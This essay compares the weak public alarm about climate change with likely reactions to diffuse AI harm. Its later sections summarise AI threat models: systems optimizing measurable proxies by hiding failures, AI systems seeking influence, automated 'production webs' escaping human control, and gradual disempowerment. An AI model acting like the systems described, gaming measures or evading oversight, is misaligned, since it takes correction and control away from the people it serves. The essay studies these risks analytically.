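# Weak alarm at threats without a perpetrator: climate change and AI risk

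## Perpetrators, side effects and kinds of alarm

A threat without a perpetrator is a danger that nobody appears to intend. Climate change is the usual example, because billions of people burn fuel to heat their homes and get to work, and none of them does it to warm the planet. Some psychologists, among them Daniel Gilbert in a 2006 newspaper essay, have argued that such a danger leaves people calmer than it should. Some of the harms that researchers expect from artificial intelligence (AI) are similar, since they would come from competition between companies and from the combined effects of many systems, with no person or machine aiming at the result. Would people feel alarm in time to prevent an AI catastrophe that nobody intended?

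Alarm here means the fear, anger or outrage that makes a danger feel urgent. Someone who tells a pollster they are concerned about a danger may feel no alarm.

Even for climate change, it is not obvious that the lack of a perpetrator weakens alarm. The philosopher Dale Jamieson has written for decades about why climate change fits so badly with ordinary ideas of blame, most fully in *Responsibility and Climate Change* (2015). In a 2010 paper, he compared climate change with the standard case of wrongdoing, in which one identifiable person deliberately harms another. He conceded in a note that he was assuming a problem feels less urgent the further it departs from the standard case, and that this assumption deserved investigation.

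### Four kinds of cause

If villagers fall ill because their well water contains arsenic, the illness could have come about in four different ways.

Someone may have caused the harm on purpose. People have long used arsenic as a weapon, and *A Review of Groundwater Arsenic Contamination in Bangladesh* mentions evidence that poisoners in Italy killed political opponents with it.

Someone may have been careless. For example, the owner of a smelter up the hill keeps waste in an unlined pit to save money and never checks where the rain carries it. The owner has nothing against the villagers.

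Harm may result from the combined effect of many people's ordinary acts. For example, a hundred farmers might each spray an arsenic-based pesticide on their own fields. The combined run-off hurts people, even though no single farm puts enough into the ground to hurt anybody.

A glass of water could contain the same arsenic whether it came from human activity or from natural sources. *Bio-Based Nanomaterials for Groundwater Arsenic Remediation* lists metal smelting, industrial waste and pesticide run-off among the human sources, along with natural ones such as volcanic eruptions and the weathering of rock.

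The short names for these causes are intent, carelessness, accumulation and nature. A perpetrator is a person, group or machine that people believe caused a harm and can be blamed for it. The poisoner is a perpetrator, and so is the smelter's owner, who intended no harm. An unintended harm can therefore still have a perpetrator. If one negligent laboratory caused an AI catastrophe, for example, the catastrophe would be unintended, but the public would still know whom to blame.

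"No perpetrator" can describe either of the remaining cases, accumulation and nature. They are easy to confuse because the villagers find no culprit in either. But no human act put the arsenic in the rock, whereas the farmers' acts are the whole cause of their case, even though no single act is large enough, or ill-meant enough, to blame. If people react only to intent, accumulation and nature should leave them equally unmoved. If they react to human causes as such, the farmers should provoke a stronger reaction than the rock. An experiment that compares a murder with a flood cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the murder has both intent and a human cause and the flood has neither. The cases also differ in practice, because farmers can stop spraying and a government can make them stop, though when most of the villagers are farmers themselves, they have some reason not to look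 for a culprit.

Blame weakens gradually as harm shifts from one person's deliberate act to the combined effects of many people's actions. Jamieson's 2010 paper illustrates this with a series of stolen bicycles, which a university course handout, *Dale Jamieson, Climate Change (=CC), Responsibility, and Justice*, sets out in six steps. In the first, Jack steals Jill's bicycle. In the second, Jack is one of a group of strangers who each independently take one part of it. In the third, Jack takes one part from each of a large number of bicycles, including Jill's. In the fourth, they live on different continents, and Jill loses her bicycle at the end of a chain of events that began when Jack ordered a used one. In the fifth, Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up a material that bicycle makers need. The sixth combines these changes, so that many people who don't know each other set off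 events that leave many future people elsewhere in the world without bicycles. These people still lose something because of what others did, but it is hard to say who harmed whom.

Jamieson gives a reason why the contributors themselves feel so little. Suppose many people each drop an invisible pinch of something into a blender, and a man drinks the mixture and finds it chalky. Each contributor may be responsible for a little of the chalkiness, but it is hard to feel responsible. In the case of the well, a chemist could at least work out each farm's share, because the amounts of arsenic add up. Jamieson argues that the effects of greenhouse gas emissions do not add up in this way, and that nobody will ever trace a storm to one car journey, because thresholds and feedbacks at several scales lie between them. He notes that whole nations sometimes feel jointly responsible, as in wartime, but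 that this seems to need a specific enemy, which climate change lacks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) similarly notes that it is hard to instill a sense of responsibility in people whose acts do damage only in combination with other people's, and *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility can become diffuse even inside a single organization.

Real cases do not always fall under one cause. Before the 1970s people in Bangladesh drank surface water, and the pathogens in it caused epidemics of diarrhoeal disease. *Cutaneous Malignancy due to Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* recounts that the government and international organizations then introduced shallow tube wells, and that the arsenic in the new water was discovered only years later. *A Conceptual Model to be Used for Community-based Drinking-water Improvements* estimates that the arsenic reached about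 35 million people, and cites a description of the episode as the largest mass poisoning in history. The arsenic had a natural source, but people drank it because of a public health programme. The poisoning was therefore also a side effect, meaning a result that an actor brings about, and may foresee, without aiming at it. A critic who thinks the programme's sponsors should have tested for arsenic at the outset would call it carelessness.

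So the kind of cause people see depends partly on who is looking, and they argue over it. Jamieson gives the campaign against slavery as an example. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox tried to make an ordinary purchase look like taking part in a crime. He told British households that with every pound of West Indian sugar they were in effect consuming two ounces of human flesh.

Foreseen side effects are also hard to classify, because they lie between carelessness and intent. The smelter's owner might know that the pit leaks, for example, but keep it because a lined one costs more. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI harms by accountability, gives such cases their own category, "willful indifference". It sorts harms through a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether a unified group was primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the harm belongs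 under diffusion of responsibility. The example given is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from several companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. If there was such a group, the remaining questions are whether it expected the technology to have a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. Diffusion of responsibility corresponds to accumulation, and the last two questions identify intent. The scheme has no category for nature, because it covers only harm that AI technology has brought about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a coarser division into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse corresponds to intent, and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment, are closest to accumulation. A malfunction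 could fit several categories, depending on whether people blame the developer, the machine or nobody.

### Optimization pressure

The farmers' arsenic builds up because nobody tracks the total. A process can also drive accumulation by rewarding the harmful act each time it occurs.

Suppose twenty firms drill wells in a district, and all of them test the water for arsenic before handing over a well. The test adds a tenth to the price. Arsenic has no taste, so customers cannot tell by drinking the water whether a well was tested. One firm drops the test and lowers its price, and customers switch to it. Some rivals then drop the test too. Others keep testing until they go out of business, and new firms copy the ones that remain. After some years no firm in the district tests its wells, although no firm or customer set out to end testing across the district.

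This is optimization pressure, a process that keeps selecting whatever scores best on some measure and so pushes towards certain outcomes, whether or not anyone chose them. In the example, customers select by price, which carries no information about arsenic.

The economist Andrei Shleifer described the same mechanism for child labour in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). If one firm hires children to cut its prices, its competitors must hire children too or go out of business. Owners with a conscience are willing to give up some income to behave well, but falling prices reduce their income, and with it the amount they will give up. People tend to blame the result on greed, but Shleifer argues that competition would spread the practice whether or not owners were greedy. He does not conclude that competition corrupts in the long run, because it also makes societies richer,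 and richer societies pay more for decent conduct, both privately and through law enforcement.

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State shows a safety check weakening in this way. The state licenses private garages to do the tests, and a garage that fails a car may lose a customer whose repairs are worth thousands of dollars a year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. The extra leniency was greatest for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which counts against the explanation that garages with more competitors tested cleaner cars.

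The inspectors who pass a car that pollutes too much knowingly break the law, but none of them aims to make the testing system largely ineffective. A harm can therefore come from optimization pressure and still involve thousands of small perpetrators, none of whom planned the overall harm.

Selection can cause harm without anyone being guilty of even that much. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models competing laboratories and assumes that no scientist ever cheats. Methods vary between laboratories, and those of the laboratories that publish more spread further, through copying and through students who found laboratories of their own. Over time the methods get worse and the share of false findings rises, because sloppy methods yield publishable results faster. Having laboratories repeat one another's work slows the decline in the model but doesn't stop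 it. Smaldino and McElreath compare this process to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which grew long over generations without any animal stretching it. The outcome depends on the model's set-up, however. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) lets laboratories spend effort on theory to pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and finds that under some conditions the pressure to publish is compatible with good science.

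The idea has a mathematical version, which goes back to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Call the measure M and what people actually want G. Raising the pressure means keeping a smaller share of the candidates, those with the highest M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the effect on the average G of the remaining candidates depends on whether very large values of G are more common than very large errors in M. If they are, selecting on M continues to find good candidates. If the errors are more common, the top scorers are increasingly those whose scores overstate their worth, so harder selection stops helping and in the worst case lowers the average G. This result doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses research on AI training, where engineers select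 systems by score, to reach the same conclusion that the gap between measure and goal widens with pressure, whatever the optimizer intends.

### What a weak response can mean

The claim that people respond weakly to a threat without a perpetrator can mean four things. They may judge the harm less severe, for example by estimating less damage from the same poisoned well when the arsenic came from rock than when a murderer put it there. They may feel less anger. They may give the threat low priority compared with other problems. Or they may do less about it, whether the action is a villager walking to another well or a parliament passing a law.

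These measures can vary independently. Suppose a poisoner kills one man in a village. His neighbours are furious and talk of little else for a month, although they would agree that an epidemic is far worse than one death. In another village, arsenic from the rock slowly sickens several hundred people. Everyone there agrees that this is much worse than a single murder, but nobody is angry because no one caused it. Most families also rank it below the price of rice because the illness takes years to develop. Then a district engineer uses a small grant to drill a new well below 150 metres, where the water in Bangladesh is generally safe, and the poisoning stops. The second village scores high on severity and action but low on anger and priority.

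Surveys of priorities are especially easy to misread. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, a report for the polling company Gallup, Saad (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led American voters' priorities in late October 2026. A voter who puts the economy first may still think that a pandemic or an AI catastrophe would do far more damage than a recession, but consider it less likely, further off, or beyond the control of anyone on the ballot.

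Public concern about a risk can be far out of proportion to the harm it does. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman (1994) put the correlation between the two at about 0.2, which means that differences in harm account for about four per cent of the differences in concern. The figure is a round number, and because "concern" could cover anger, fear and the priority people give a risk, it is little help in identifying which of these is out of proportion to the harm.

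People can be terrified of a flood or an epidemic without having anyone to be angry with, so an experiment that finds little anger does not show that people feel little alarm. Neither fear nor anger determines what people will do, or when. In Bangladesh, people had used the wells for years before anyone knew there was a reason for alarm.

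## The argument from climate change

In 2006 an editor at the *Los Angeles Times* asked the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert why, if global warming was as dangerous as Al Gore said, people weren't "freaking out about it". The editor did not accept that people simply ignore the future, since they quit smoking and save for retirement. Gilbert answered in an essay that the newspaper printed on 2 July, and he posted the full text on Random House's website as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that have four features, and that terrorism has all of them and global warming has none.

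### Gilbert's four features

One feature is an agent who intends the harm. Gilbert thinks that people pay far more attention to deliberate acts than to accidents because our ancestors' survival depended on working out what other people knew, wanted and planned. He said that anthrax killed roughly nobody in a typical year, while influenza killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people. In his view, anthrax still worries people more because an anthrax attack is deliberate and influenza is a natural accident. He joked that global warming "lacks a mustache", and thought that if a brutal dictator had inflicted it on the United States, fighting it would be the country's top priority.

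People also act when something morally offends them, by disgusting or insulting them. Gilbert wrote that every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has one about atmospheric chemistry. He guessed that millions would protest if eating kittens caused climate change.

The threat also has to be near in time. People duck a baseball within milliseconds, but the ability to plan for distant dangers evolved much more recently and works less reliably. Finally, the change has to be abrupt, because people stop noticing what changes slowly. Traffic in Los Angeles became far denser over a few decades, and drivers only grumbled. Gilbert thought they would have shut down the city if the same increase had happened in a day.

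The comparison of anthrax with influenza is weak evidence that intent matters. Influenza comes every winter and most people who catch it recover, while anthrax is rare, unfamiliar and often fatal, so it might frighten people more even if nobody had ever used it as a weapon. Gilbert's other example is better because it keeps the damage and suddenness of a terrorist attack and removes only the intent. He wrote that if lightning had brought two airliners down on a New York skyscraper, few people would be able to name the date. But he was guessing, and about memory rather than alarm. Many people also know when the Titanic sank, although that was an accident.

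Gilbert repeated the argument on US public radio in December 2019, and KSJD published the transcript as *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*. He now called the four features intention, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. He said that if the same changes in the climate were an Iranian plot, the United States would be dropping nuclear bombs. The Happiness Lab's *Why We're Better With Some Threats Than Others* (2025) re-runs a podcast interview on the same theme.

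The radio interviewer raised two cases that bear on how much intent matters. She pointed out that some farmers were already losing crops to climate change. Gilbert replied that these were the people up in arms about it, as his theory predicts. But nobody set out to harm the farmers, so if they are alarmed because the damage has reached them, a threat can raise alarm without intent. The interviewer also played part of a speech by the activist Greta Thunberg, who accuses older generations of failing the young. Thunberg doesn't claim that anyone wanted to warm the planet, so her speech adds moral offence but not intent. Gilbert called the speech effective, citing the fact that people were still discussing it. That shows that it drew attention, but not that it changed what anyone did.

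These examples leave it unclear how the four features are supposed to combine. In several of them, Gilbert adds a single feature to climate change, such as a dictator, the eating of kittens or a sudden flood, and predicts that people would then respond strongly. Taken literally, this means that any one feature is enough, and that climate change leaves people calm because it lacks all four. If a threat needed all four to alarm people, no accident could alarm anyone, which is plainly false. People would flee a burning theatre without waiting to learn whether the fire was arson. Gilbert himself remarked at a conference in 2007 that the smell of fire would empty the theatre in a minute, according to notes on the talk by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman.

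### Markowitz and Shariff's six obstacles

The psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff gave the argument a more academic form in *Climate Change and Moral Judgement*, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012. They asked why climate change fails to strike people as a moral emergency, starting from polls in which Americans gave it low priority. In one 2011 poll, only 26% said it should be a top priority.

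"Climate change and moral judgement" (Markowitz and Shariff, 2012) describes six obstacles to seeing climate change as a moral problem. It is abstract and takes effort to understand, so it produces no quick gut reaction. Nobody causes it on purpose. People who are told they contribute to it defend themselves against feeling guilty. Uncertain forecasts leave room for wishful thinking. The issue has become tied to political identity, which divides people who might otherwise agree. And many of the victims live far away or haven't been born.

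The lack of intent behind climate change has been called "the blamelessness of unintentional action". The idea is that people make moral judgements quickly and intuitively, and react much more strongly to intentional harm. In an experiment in *Moral contamination*, participants gave an average immorality rating of 6.14 to someone who deliberately knocked a child down and broke the child's arm, and 0.56 to someone who did the same by accident. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on blame, reports that people in different cultures blame intentional wrongs more than unintentional ones, even when the latter have severe consequences.

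If intuitions work this way, a person could accept that humans cause climate change and still not feel that anybody has done wrong. Markowitz and Shariff argued that such a person has less motivation to put it right. Their argument connects two features that Gilbert lists separately, since it makes the lack of intent one reason for the lack of moral offence. They admitted, however, that research had yet to confirm that people see climate change as unintended. They also suggested ways for campaigners to get round each obstacle.

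In *Is climate change an ethical issue?*, Markowitz (2012) put that question to young adults. Using the data, the philosopher Ewan Kingston calculated in *Climate Change as a three part ethical problem* that 23% of the undergraduates who believed that human activity affects the climate said climate change was not an ethical or moral issue. So most of these students did not deny that an unintended harm can be a moral issue. But people can easily agree that something is an ethical issue without feeling any anger about it.

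The 26% figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Economy Dominates Public’s Agenda, Dims Hopes for the Future* (2011), a survey of 1,503 American adults. Respondents could rate any number of 22 issues as a top priority for the president and Congress, and only obesity, at 19%, ranked below global warming. Their priorities clearly depended on much more than whether someone intended the harm. Terrorism came third at 73%, as Gilbert would expect, but the economy (87%) and jobs (84%) ranked above it, and unemployment is rarely caused on purpose. Crime, which has more obvious perpetrators than almost anything else on the list, got 44%, well below the budget deficit at 64%.

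Opinion about global warming also varied too much for the lack of a perpetrator to explain all of it. Pew Research Center found that 41% of Democrats called it a top priority, against 10% of Republicans. Pew also reported that the share of all Americans who did so fell from 38% in 2007 to 28% in 2010, although climate change had no more of a perpetrator in 2007 than in 2010. Markowitz and Shariff can explain the party gap by political identity. The fall coincided with a recession, which may have pushed other issues down the list.

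### What the bicycle cases remove

Jamieson reached a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change* (2006) begins with a standard case of wrongdoing, in which Jack deliberately steals Jill's bicycle. The culprit and victim are clear, and everything happens close together in time and space. Each later case removes some of these features, until the last has the structure of climate change.

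| Case | What it removes | Does Jack still take something on purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jack steals Jill's bicycle | Nothing | Yes |
| 2. Strangers each take one part of it | A single culprit for the whole loss | Yes |
| 3. Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles | A single victim who bears the whole loss | Yes |
| 4. Jack orders a used bicycle, and Jill loses hers on another continent | Nearness in space, a short chain of causes, and intent | No |
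| 5. Jack uses up a material centuries before Jill is born | Nearness in time, a victim who already exists, and intent | No |
| 6. Many people's acts leave many future people elsewhere without bicycles | All of these | No |

Jamieson thinks that in the last case some people may entirely lose the sense that Jack has done wrong. He argues that people tend not to see climate change as a moral problem, so they don't act on it with the urgency they bring to moral problems.

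None of the cases removes intent alone. The fourth removes it, but also removes Jack's physical closeness to the bicycle. To isolate the effect of intent, one would need a case in which Jack rides off on Jill's bicycle because he mistakes it for his own. Jamieson's 2015 paper comes close with a case in which Jack has a seizure and breaks Jill's model airplane. Jack caused the damage, but nobody would hold him morally responsible. However, the seizure removes choice as well as intent, whereas people who drive or fly choose to do so.

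The philosopher Stephen Gardiner objects that the last bicycle case makes climate change look more innocent than it is. As Kingston reports, Gardiner points out that losing the chance to own a bicycle is fairly minor, that some emissions serve only luxury, that climate change already harms people who live near the emitters, and that rich countries have kept emitting heavily despite promising to stop. In his alternative example, George and his friends set off fireworks over a river for fun, and burning debris falls on the poorer neighbourhoods on the far side. They know that houses may catch fire and keep promising to cut back, but each display is bigger than the last. Most readers will blame George even though he doesn't want to burn anyone's house down.

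If Gardiner's comparison is fair, climate change could provoke a lot of blame even though no one intends harm. Kingston thinks the comparison overcorrects, making climate change seem more likely to provoke blame than it is. Fireworks are a pastime, while almost every part of the economy produces emissions. George's victims set off no fireworks themselves, but many of the people threatened by climate change are significant emitters. The debris from fireworks also lands at once, whereas emissions take time to have their effects.

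### The argument in four steps

Gilbert, Markowitz and Shariff did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. People feel strong alarm at a danger only if they think that somebody intends it.
2. People think that nobody intends climate change.
3. So people feel only weak alarm about climate change.
4. People and governments do little about a danger that raises only weak alarm.

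It would follow that people and governments do little about climate change. The word "only" in the opening premise is too strong, because the smell of fire in a theatre alarms people even if they don't think anybody started the fire deliberately. But a weaker premise, that people feel more alarm when they think somebody intends the danger, doesn't support the third step. It implies that climate change alarms people less than an attack that did the same harm would, but they could still be very alarmed. The argument needs a premise between these two, such as that people rarely feel strong alarm at a slow and distant danger unless somebody intends it.

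A researcher could test whether intent increases alarm by describing the same danger to two groups and telling only one that someone caused it deliberately. If both groups were equally alarmed, the premise would be false. The researcher would have to measure fear as well as anger, because the two can affect people's judgment of risk differently. *Emotional reactions to climate change* (Böhm, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which fear made people think a risk was greater and anger made them think it was smaller. Having someone to blame for a danger might therefore make people angrier about it but less worried. Neither ratings of how immoral it is to break a child's arm nor experiments in which people judge intended damage to be larger can settle this, since neither measures how threatened people feel.

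The claim that people see climate change as unintended would fail if surveys found that many people think somebody is knowingly inflicting it. Some people do think this. *Dale Jamieson, Climate Change (=CC), Responsibility, and Justice* records that President Museveni of Uganda called it an act of aggression by the rich against the poor. Others attribute climate change mainly to long-term planetary trends, as 44% of American voters did in a 2009 poll that Jamieson cites. Markowitz and Shariff's obstacle is meant to apply to people who accept that humans are responsible but think nobody intended it.

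People may see a harmful side effect as intentional. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* describes an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which the chairman of a company is told that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Most participants said that he harmed the environment intentionally, although that wasn't his aim. People who believe that oil executives also knew about the harm and didn't care may well see climate change as intentional. Those who think the executives didn't foresee the damage can still blame them if they should have foreseen it.

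Researchers can measure directly whether alarm about climate change is weak. Böhm and colleagues analysed a June 2016 survey of 4,048 people in France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom. Of five emotions about climate change, people felt worry most intensely and guilt least. This ranking doesn't show whether the worry was strong enough to count as alarm. People who thought that humans cause climate change, or who had moral concerns about it, tended to report more worry and outrage. That suggests a human cause may be enough to provoke some outrage, even if nobody intended the harm, though the correlation can't show whether the belief or the outrage came first.

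In support of the last premise, about action, the psychologist Elke Weber argues in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that worry drives decisions about managing risk, and that people who are not alarmed take no precautions. She draws on research in several fields. Strong action without alarm, or strong alarm without action, would count against the premise. The European survey partly supports it. Worry and outrage were associated with an intention to use less energy at home, but support for higher taxes and prices was associated with hope and guilt instead. These are all answers to a questionnaire, and governments can also act, or fail to act, for reasons that have little to do with how the public feels.

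### Four missing features at once

Even if every step held, climate change would be a poor test of how much intent matters. On Gilbert's account, it lacks an intending agent, moral offence, nearness in time and abruptness, while terrorism has all four. Comparing the two therefore can't show which of these features explains the difference in alarm.

A little arithmetic makes this plain. Suppose that each feature adds a fixed amount to the alarm that a threat raises, and call the amounts *a* for the agent, *m* for moral offence, *n* for nearness and *s* for suddenness. Suppose also, generously, that Pew's priorities measure alarm. Terrorism scored 73 and global warming 26, so that

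*a* + *m* + *n* + *s* = 47.

The equation would hold whether the agent accounted for all 47 points or none of them. Threats can have or lack the four features in sixteen combinations, and Gilbert's comparison covers only two, the one with all four features and the one with none. More examples of those two kinds would only give another estimate of the same total.

The features may not even add up in this simple way. According to Kingston, Gardiner argues that delay makes no moral difference, because a person who plants a time bomb under a school is equally guilty whether it goes off in a hundred seconds or a hundred years. Kingston replies that delay might matter when nobody intends the harm. If George's fireworks scattered something that poisoned people a century later, he might seem less guilty than he does in the original case. The effect of a missing agent would then depend on how far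 off the harm was, so no single number could describe it.

Kingston makes the same point about moral responsibility more generally. He lists eight features that make responsibility for climate change hard to assign, including the lack of intent, the distance of the victims and the number of people involved, and argues that none of them would be enough to do so on its own. For example, setting a booby trap in a time capsule is wrong even if nobody opens it for centuries. If the features matter mainly in combination, climate change could seem blameless even if the lack of intent alone does little to create that impression.

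None of this weakens Gilbert's explanation of why climate change leaves people calm, because climate change lacks all four features, whichever matters most. His explanation is harder to apply to a threat that has some of them. If interacting AI systems shut down a country's hospitals overnight without anyone intending it, the harm would be sudden and immediate, and the public's response to climate change would be a poor guide to how people would react.

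## The extension to diffuse AI harm

Gilbert's essay reached people worried about AI within days. Three days after it appeared in print as *If only gay sex caused global warming* (Gilbert, 2006), James Hughes forwarded it to a mailing list about existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A little over an hour later, Tyler Emerson forwarded it to SL4, a list whose members discussed the dangers of AI. Neither added a comment, but Hughes's subject line, "Brains tuned to respond to specific risk signals", leaves out global warming, as if the point applied to risks in general.

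The usual AI scenario of those years was a single powerful machine with the wrong goal, which would have given people a culprit. Gilbert's argument applies better to diffuse AI harm, which builds up from many AI systems and many people's decisions without anyone intending it. No single step would offend people much, the worst harm would be years away, and little would seem to change from one year to the next. On this view, people will feel as little alarm as they have felt about climate change, and will act too late or not at all.

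### What does the optimizing

Four especially influential accounts of diffuse AI harm differ on what drives the harm and how calmly people will respond to it.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) first describes harm with no agent behind it, then a second kind of failure in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves. In the first part, the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from the limits of trial and error. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly measure success. Machine learning searches through huge numbers of strategies for whatever scores best, so it makes measurable goals much easier to reach but helps less with goals that are hard to measure.

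One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement. A city wants less crime but can't measure crime directly, so it rewards its police for reducing complaints and making residents feel safe. At first, better policing improves both measures. Under enough pressure, the police and their software turn to hiding failures and suppressing complaints, which improves the measures more. Machine learning and the city's own system of rewards together drive this change. Nobody intends it; the officials chose those measures because they seemed to track safety. They can correct the measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes so complicated that they need AI for the corrections too, and that AI is also optimizing for something measurable.

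Christiano expects many people to sense vaguely that something has gone wrong, and he expects mostly misdirected populist campaigns for reform. He expects educated elites to disagree about whether anything is wrong at all, partly because people really will be getting richer. The public in his scenario lacks a shared diagnosis. The scenario also includes a good deal of ordinary wrongdoing, with companies manipulating customers and stealing from them. This would offend people if they found out, even though nobody planned the overall drift.

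Andrew Critch, who wrote *TASRA* with Stuart Russell, emphasizes competition more. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), he describes a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Critch calls such a process robust because disturbing one participant doesn't stop it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who does which step.

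Critch's main example is the "production web", a group of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. He tells several versions of the story. Software replaces the managers first in one and the engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate as well. In every version, people become unable to stop the companies from using up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need. The optimization comes from competition, which eliminates slower producers. Shutting down one company would change little, because another would take over its part. He adds that it's equally correct to describe the outcome as the work of many agents, each with a significant role and none chiefly responsible. A public looking for someone to blame could therefore find many candidates.

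Critch's processes can also be fast. In one of his stories, two countries each set up a system that retaliates automatically against any attack it detects, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In a quick version of the production web, the automated companies give people free houses and food, and almost everyone is delighted. Governments act against the companies more slowly than they would against a pandemic because the companies appear beneficial. A pandemic usually has no perpetrator either, so the slow response in Critch's story comes from the apparent benefits rather than the lack of a perpetrator.

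Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with what she calls an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

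No single process does the optimizing in this example. The damage grows through feedback, as when citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Nobody intends the whole collapse, but Kasirzadeh's scenario includes propagandists, identity thieves and people who engineer biological weapons, who intend parts of it. Gilbert's theory predicts that the public would find all of them alarming. People might spend years alarmed about hackers and terrorists without noticing how fragile everything else had become.

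*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has more reason to educate them and listen to them than one funded by oil. If AI did most of the work and staffed the security forces, and taxes on AI companies' profits paid for the state, every government could end up like the oil-funded one.

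In diffuse AI harm, the optimization comes from several kinds of competition at once. Firms compete for customers, states for power, and ideas and songs for attention. The people involved only follow their own incentives, as when a manager automates to keep up with a rival or a lonely person talks to an AI companion because it is patient. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

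Kulveit and colleagues give reasons, mostly unrelated to the psychology of threats, why people might fail to notice or stop the process. People might not notice because the economy would be growing and public services improving while human influence shrank. If they did notice, their remedies might weaken other safeguards. For instance, if the state supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, they would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on their taxes. Automated police might also break up protests before they grew. So even a thoroughly alarmed public could fail to stop the process.

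### A worked scenario

A simplified version of Critch's production web shows what might alarm people and when. Suppose twenty companies of equal size supply a country's food shops.

One company lets an AI system choose its suppliers and set its prices, with a manager approving each decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with such teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. The company's costs fall, and it starts to grow by 12% a year while its rivals grow by 2%. It lays off most of its purchasing staff, who blame the company. The harm to them is immediate and abrupt, and they may find it insulting, so three of Gilbert's features are present. But it looks like an ordinary round of layoffs to everyone else.

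The company's rivals start to use AI too. If companies with a fifth of the remaining sales switch each year, AI-assisted companies have more than half of the market by the end of the third year. If no rivals switched, the first company would need just over 31 years to reach half through faster growth. Checking every decision now slows a company down, so managers start to check only the large decisions, and later none. More buyers lose their jobs, and each employer can say, with some truth, that it had no choice. Some of the buyers blame their employers and others blame AI, while shoppers enjoy cheaper food and see no threat.

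After a few years the distributors' systems deal mainly with the AI systems of farms, haulage firms and banks. Contracts change thousands of times a day, and the regulator can no longer find out why milk costs more in one town than in the next. Humans lose more control at this stage than at any other, but there is no visible harm to blame anyone for, and none of Gilbert's features is present.

The regulator eventually warns the government, which requires a human to approve every large contract. Food prices rise by a tenth within weeks. In a neighbouring country without the rule, they stay low. The rule now causes plenty of alarm, because the price rise is immediate and abrupt and has a perpetrator, the minister who signed the order. Some shoppers will accuse the minister of making them poorer on purpose. The government withdraws the rule. Critch's third version of the production web has a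 similar episode, in which countries with strict regulations either loosen them or fall behind.

Years later, other uses of land and electricity have become more profitable than growing food, and the systems abruptly stop delivering to poor towns. The hunger is immediate and most people would find it outrageous, but nobody intends it. People blame the distributors, the companies that built the software and the government that gave way, but by then nobody remembers how to run the food supply without the systems.

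Alarm in this scenario is weak in the middle, when managers could still have taken back control, and strong at the end, when people can see the harm. Intent can't explain the difference because it is missing throughout. The scenario is invented, and a small accident could change it. If a software fault emptied the shops for a week in the third year, people might be frightened in time, whether or not they thought somebody had caused it deliberately.

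### How far AI resembles climate change

Diffuse AI harm shares the lack of an overall intention with climate change, but the resemblance is looser on the other features.

| | Climate change | Diffuse AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody aims to warm the planet | Nobody aims at the overall result, though criminals may aim at parts of it |
| Moral offence | Little, according to Gilbert | Little at the loss of control, more at layoffs, fraud or manipulation |
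| Nearness in time | Some damage now, more later | Lost jobs early, loss of control later |
| Abruptness | Changes over decades | May change over years, or end in a sudden collapse |
| Contributors | Billions of people who use fossil fuels | Firms, governments and users, who rely on models from a small number of companies |
| Benefits | Immediate, for people who use the energy | Immediate, for people who use the AI |
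| Agreed physical measure | Concentration of carbon dioxide in the air | None |

AI is changing much faster than the climate, which should make it more alarming according to Gilbert's theory. But speed also leaves less time to turn alarm into laws. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner warns that people who work on AI safety may have less time than the climate movement had.

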